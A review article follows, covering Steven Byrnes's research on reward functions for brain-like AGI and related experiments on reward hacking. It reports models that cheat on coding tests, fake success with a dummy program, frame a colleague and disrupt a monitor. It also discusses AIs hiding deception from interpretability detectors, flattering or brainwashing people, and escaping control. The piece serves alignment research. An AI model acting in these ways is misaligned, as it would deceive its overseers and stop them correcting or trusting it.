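*LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) argues that this process hasn't gone far. Models still reason in mostly readable language, although RLVR does little to keep it readable. In a made-up example, imitation raises the chance of solving a task from almost nothing to 0.1 percent, and RLVR raises it from there to 90 percent. RLVR makes the model useful but supplies only about 10 bits of the selection, compared with hundreds from imitation. A commenter objected that those few bits could set the model's goals. Byrnes largely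 accepted this, and he considers it a bad sign that comparatively little RLVR already causes obvious problems.

In August 2026, Byrnes matched the ways models misbehave to the ways companies train them. Models pick up human vices such as spite and jealousy through imitation, and training on human approval teaches them to flatter. Automatic checkers encourage them to be ruthlessly literal, and approval from another language model encourages them to try to trick that model. Byrnes was classifying visible behavior, so his classification doesn't establish whether any of these models has hidden motives.

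### Experiments on models that learn to cheat

Anthropic reported in 2025 that language models that learned to cheat in its coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders can't inspect those models or environments, so the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

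The models attempted programming-contest problems in an environment with three loopholes that let them pass the tests without a correct solution. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention them, but the researchers had first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model mainly for passing the tests, whether or not it used a loophole. For comparison, the researchers trained models with the loopholes closed.

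All four models learned to cheat in most runs of the first version, but only the Olmo models did in the second. Six further tests measured wider misalignment. The Olmo models trained on documents averaged between 5.7 and 12.8 percent misaligned responses. The increase over the comparison run was clear for the larger Olmo but less so for the smaller. Most of it came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. In the worst run the model did so 65 percent of the time, while no other test exceeded 5.5 percent. The documents alone had made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began.

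*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a newer experiment by Yudelson and Ivanov, found even less spread. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of coding tasks without telling them about any loopholes, and both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and learned to replace a system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on the same kinds of misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward, though they can't rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have changed this.

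*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) again found that misalignment rose when models started to cheat, and did not rise in runs where they never cheated. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models cheated but scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to cheat. So what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how the prompt describes the rewarded act, which a simple reading of Byrnes's argument leaves out.

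These results support the general worry that rewarding cheating can change more than the cheating itself, but they are weak evidence about hidden motives. Golechha and colleagues did see behavior that resembled concealment when they used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model: the larger Olmo more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly, then cheated without mentioning it. They suspect that it had memorized the trick, which would not require a wish to hide anything. Neither they nor Yudelson and Ivanov punished detectable cheating while letting undetected cheating earn rewards, so it remains untested in these models whether punishing lies leads to wanting not to get caught.

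## August 2025 to 2026: the reward designs Byrnes finds more promising

If rewarding visible behavior eventually teaches an AI to want not to get caught, programmers might try to stop that learning partway. Byrnes explored this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). A brain-like AGI would run two learning processes at once, one that updates its beliefs about the world and one that updates its desires to fit the reward function. Byrnes calls it "over-sculpting" when the desire updates continue until the desires fit even the reward function's errors, and "under-sculpting" when the updates stop early. The AGI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but programmers could turn off some or all of the desire updates.

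Byrnes doubts that turning off all updates after a set time would work. It would help only if the AGI first learned the desire its programmers intended and began exploiting errors later. He expects it to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because a person who catches a lie gets annoyed right away, and the AGI can learn from that reaction. So he looked for cases where human brains stop some updates but not others.

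### Ever worse deals

In Byrnes's test case, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will land in the eye of an alien too far away for anyone on Earth ever to observe. In exchange, Omega will keep 100,000 people from contracting HIV. Nobody will ever know, and Byrnes presses the button. Omega then returns each day with a worse deal. By day 10, the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse, and he refuses to press it.

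An AI trained on behaviorist rewards gets a similar series of chances to break rules unnoticed, and it keeps taking them. Byrnes stops accepting offers, although the aliens can't retaliate, because the thought of their deaths is immediately unpleasant to him, like a stubbed toe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tea brings a reward of 1 and the thought of the dead planet brings −50. Byrnes then gets a net reward of −49 for pressing the button. The AI's reward function doesn't account for anything its overseers don't observe, so the AI gets a reward of 1 and learns to press.

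The aliens may have no faces and may communicate by gurgling, so they wouldn't set off the brain's crude detectors for people. People still feel compassion for them because the learned predictor responds to thoughts about others and doesn't unlearn that response when nobody is present. In August 2025, Byrnes took this as a sign that pausing the predictor's updates is part of what makes people decent.

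Byrnes corrected himself in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). He still accepts his account of the predictor, but no longer sees a general link between pausing updates and kindness. The key feature of the Omega case is that the reward tracks the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing updates alone produces phobias and risk aversion. Someone terrified of spiders can meet thousands of harmless garden spiders and stay terrified, because the fear keeps triggering itself and nothing in the brain corrects it.

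Commenters on the August post thought Byrnes was too generous to humans. One guessed that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing the button, and that most people behave well because they need others and fear the police. Another pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves without objecting, and attributed much of moral progress to culture and deliberate reasoning. Byrnes replied that he would expect any learning agent to be indifferent by default, as he is to whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. His argument requires only that some people would refuse Omega, since that would prove a reward function can have that result. This is enough to make the research worth doing, but an AGI's designers would need a reward function that produces compassion far more reliably than human drives have.

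### Sympathy, approval and pride

Byrnes wants to adapt two human drives for AGI. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe a friend feels good and unpleasant to believe a friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the same drive when the friend's feelings are about oneself. Both have reversed forms for enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. Byrnes would leave out the reversed forms by permanently setting the AGI to regard everyone as a friend. He is not certain this would work, because on his theory people recognize an emotion in others by briefly simulating it, so an AGI might need some spite to understand spite.

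Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous. It creates a desire for people to feel as much pleasure as possible, which Byrnes calls a consequentialist desire because it is about how the world turns out. A powerful AGI with only this desire might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Or it might kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever matter feels the most pleasure.

Approval Reward works against this through pride. A person can get a little of the reward by imagining how friends would react. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels slightly proud to wear them, even when alone. Byrnes guesses that some people get reward this way 10,000 times a day. This pride is about how the person is acting now, so it can count against a plan regardless of what the plan would achieve.

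An older post excerpted in *Reward Function Design* shows why this matters. "The humans will ultimately wind up in control" is a desire about the future, and an AI could satisfy it by seizing power and giving it back later. "The humans will remain in control" rules out that plan. Byrnes imagined an AI that wants paperclips but scores each plan on the number of paperclips and whether humans remain in control, then picks a plan that does well on both. Approval Reward, however, produces both kinds of desire. For example, it also makes people want to impress a friend tomorrow, which can be a reason to deceive the friend.

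Both drives, like curiosity, are non-behaviorist. Byrnes considers this necessary for a safe reward function but far from sufficient. A reward for novelty, for example, gives the agent something to pursue that is unrelated to anyone's welfare.

In December 2025, Byrnes called for more people to work on such questions in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He estimated that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, while the rest covers how to maximize it. He argued that neuroscientists interested in AI similarly study how the brain learns from rewards and mostly ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem, which generate those rewards. One commenter said that language model researchers likewise study the few reward schemes companies already use and rarely try others.

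Another commenter suggested having computers search for good reward functions in simulated societies of agents. Byrnes thinks trial and error could help set the strength of each drive, since people at either extreme of almost any drive have serious problems. But someone first has to find a family of reward functions that includes some good ones. Even then, an AI that did well in the simulation might feel compassion for other AIs but not for people.

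### Building the drives into an AGI

The July 2026 post describes an emergency in which the builder of a brain-like AGI that is already powerful and ruthless asks Byrnes what code to write instead. Other groups will catch up within two years at most, and training needs so little computing power that governments can't easily track it.

Byrnes thinks the AGI would need three ingredients. One is a set of concepts of human emotions, labeled so that the reward code can detect them. Programmers could give the AGI emotions of its own and let it learn the labels from those, as he believes brains do. He leans instead toward having the AGI watch many videos of people, then using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to find and label the concepts it has formed.

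The AGI must also apply these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. Ordinary software for detecting faces and speech could help it learn what counts as a person. If its idea of a person is too narrow, it may care about humans as little as humans care about bacteria, and if the idea is too broad, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Finally, the AGI's thoughts about people's feelings must trigger reward. The AGI could get Sympathy Reward from watching videos, but Approval Reward requires someone to react to the AGI itself. Byrnes suggests ordinary conversation, in which the AGI solves a problem and the person says "great!" Programmers could choose whose approval counts.

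They would have less control over what the AGI becomes proud of. Byrnes describes two routes to pride with the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, people Bob admires love wine, so he takes it up to win their approval. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste and comes to admire other people who are excited about wine. Approval Reward then makes him proud to be like them.

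Byrnes distrusts the person-first approach to teaching an AGI honesty, even though it sounds like the obvious one. Suppose the AGI wants approval from a man named Hugh. Hugh will sometimes express approval for reasons other than honesty, so the consistent pattern is his approval rather than honesty. The AGI would therefore tend to learn to come across well to Hugh, by lying if necessary.

Byrnes prefers to start from a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding. Any capable agent has practical reasons to avoid confusion, so these feelings alone wouldn't make it safer. He thinks that, combined with the social drives, they could grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, and admits that the plan may appeal to him partly because it is familiar. He also calls it "a crazy and convoluted solution" that nobody would invent without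 the human example.

This is the least secure step in the design. Byrnes is still hazy about how liking something becomes pride in it, and his main evidence is his own temperament. The delight in understanding is also similar to the curiosity he thinks makes alignment harder, so the plan depends on the social drives to direct it toward good ends.

### An AGI that tells people what it finds

Byrnes calls his preferred target a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change them. It would try to work out how to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence and tell people what it found. Byrnes has often criticized plans to have AI do alignment research, but he makes an exception here because humans would have solved most of the alignment problem before building this AGI, which would mainly work on defending the world against other AIs.

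The best-known alternative is a "corrigible" AGI, which wants to help people with whatever they are already trying to do. Byrnes considers it harder to build and less useful. An AGI that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval may brainwash them. An AGI proud of being helpful might still flatter people, because most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps insisting that they are wrong. Few people are trying to protect the world from superintelligence, so corrigible assistants would mostly work on other things.

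Byrnes writes that he hates the truth-seeking AGI plan and expects it to fail, "but all the other plans I can think of seem even worse." The AGI might be wrong or have no answer, or it might be right but recommend something so drastic that people refuse to believe it. A record of good forecasts would help, and so would superhuman persuasiveness, though that would be dangerous if the AGI were misaligned. The AGI also has to care about the future enough to work on the right problems, but not so much that it escapes to solve them itself.

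Byrnes also considers building an AGI meant to act on its own. He is fairly confident that it could prevent rogue superintelligences, but it would almost certainly escape human control and might rule the world. Its idea of a good future would then have to be much closer to exactly right.

Any of these designs requires a choice about whether to keep updating the AGI's gut reactions. Suppose some system labels the AGI's actions honest or dishonest, and the AGI forms gut reactions from the labels. If the updates continue, the AGI will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If the updates stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes used to reject one plan because of the first problem, switch to another, and reject that because of the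 second.

He now says that the dilemma is unavoidable and that humans would face it even if AGI were impossible. He mostly favors continuing the updates, as humans do, and relying on the AGI's foresight to protect the values it cares about. An AGI that only gives advice would delay some of the trouble, because it could start work before new technology transforms the world. But it could still disrupt its own concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy.

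### Fooling a reward that reads thoughts

A reader of the scheming argument asked Byrnes why it wouldn't apply to non-behaviorist rewards too. An AI that learns to avoid getting caught by overseers could also learn to fake the inner signs of sincerity. AI safety researchers have long warned against training an AI on the output of interpretability tools, because training against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

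Byrnes agrees with the warning for language models, where training can alter the internal patterns that the detector reads. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that brains avoid the most direct form of this problem because they update beliefs and desires separately. The reward in a brain-like agent changes how much the agent likes a thought, while the thought's internal pattern comes from learning to predict the world. Punishing the agent for thinking about deceiving someone will make it like the idea less, but won't directly hide the idea from the detector.

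A week later Byrnes added a correction. An agent might already have two ways to deceive people, only one of which sets off the detector. The reward won't create the undetected method, but if the agent happens to use it and gets rewarded, it will use it more. The agent could also arrive at undetected deception in small steps, each of which earns a little more reward. This resembles the July 2025 argument about undetected violations, so separate updates slow the problem down but don't remove it.

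People find ways around their own social drives too. Byrnes notes that we often empathize with someone or shut them out depending on which feels better. He also conjectures that many autistic adults find innate social reactions, such as the response to eye contact, so overwhelming that they learn in early childhood to avoid them by controlling their attention. They can still tell when someone is angry, but knowing it doesn't trigger the usual reaction.

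One commenter proposed giving artificial networks a similar separation by letting rewards from interpretability tools change only the parameters that hold desires. The commenter acknowledged that nobody knows whether language models have such parameters or how to create them without making the models less capable.

### Whether pride would survive great power

Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether human decency depends on a slim chance of getting caught. When he feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might think of lies that nobody could discover, so imagining discovery wouldn't stop it. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

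On closer introspection, Byrnes noticed that he worries about getting caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people with public disagreement when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he fears failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, which gives them no reason to brainwash anyone. He now believes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the drives are set up in the right way. His introspection is weak evidence for this, because he has never held such power. He gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore as an example of a leader who stayed fairly humble through 30 years in power, but Lee never had absolute power either.

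Another worry is that desires about outcomes will eventually override other desires. An AGI that wants maximum pleasure but also wants to follow social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permit the heroin drips. Byrnes replies that an AGI with foresight would notice the drift, and that its pride in respecting people would lead it to object. He adds that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should influence the AGI without dominating it. He grants that this argument isn't conclusive. Even if a good setting exists, nobody knows what it is, and a setting that works in training might stop working once the AGI has far more options.

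In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) doubts that safe motives have to resemble human ones. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. Their reasons for refusing can be strange as long as they refuse in every dangerous situation they actually meet. He compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

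Byrnes and Carlsmith agree that safety should come from desires about actions, not only about outcomes. Carlsmith also shares the worry that an AI might find a route to its goals that its scruples don't cover, and he concedes that alien motives make its behavior harder to predict. He is optimistic partly because current models learn concepts such as honesty from human text early in training. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn without imitating people, so this reason for optimism applies poorly to it.

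### Making the AI cautious instead

A commenter on the July post favored making AIs averse to risk as a way to avoid the question of values, citing a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. The AI would value wealth w at u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where α sets how cautious it is. With α = 0.01 per dollar, a certain $500 is worth about 0.993, while unlimited wealth is worth 1. The AI would rather have the $500 than a 99 percent chance of unlimited wealth, whatever it wants the money for.

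Byrnes objects that this caution also rewards flattery. Suppose the AI can either give bad advice that sounds good and be sure of its $500, or give honest, good advice that people will accept 80 percent of the time. Honesty is then worth at most 0.8, so the AI would choose flattery even if the bad advice later leads to disaster. It would also choose rebellion over honesty if rebellion were more likely to succeed than honest advice was to be accepted and work.

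The commenter agreed that Byrnes had found a real flaw, but thought people could avoid it by letting the AI carry out its plans without having to convince them. Byrnes answered that such an AI could take whatever it wanted at no risk, so the promise of payment would no longer restrain it. They didn't settle the matter.

### Toy models and the next steps

Another commenter proposed testing non-behaviorist rewards mathematically in toy models. The simplest test would train an agent to use some information but not other information it can see, like a coding agent that sometimes sees the tests it has to pass. A harder one would train an agent to generalize from examples, but not in certain unwanted ways. Researchers would try different rewards, such as penalties on internal activity that starts out correlated with misbehavior, and find the conditions under which agents learn to misbehave quickly,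 slowly or never. The commenter also suggested checking whether prompts that permit cheating during training, which kept models better aligned in *Shallow Beliefs*, act as a rough non-behaviorist reward. Such experiments could test the claim that reading an agent's thoughts helps, but would provide little evidence about superintelligence.

Byrnes plans to study human personality next. He thinks genes that strengthen or weaken innate drives account for much of why some people care about the truth while others tell people what they want to hear. If he could work out which drives produce which personalities, he would have a better idea of which ones to build into an AGI. A commenter who had looked into the subject warned that research linking personality to genes and the brain is sparse and scattered, so he may have to start nearly from scratch. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), his yearly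 review from December 4, Byrnes kept his basic picture of the danger, in which a brain-like learning algorithm proves more powerful than language models.
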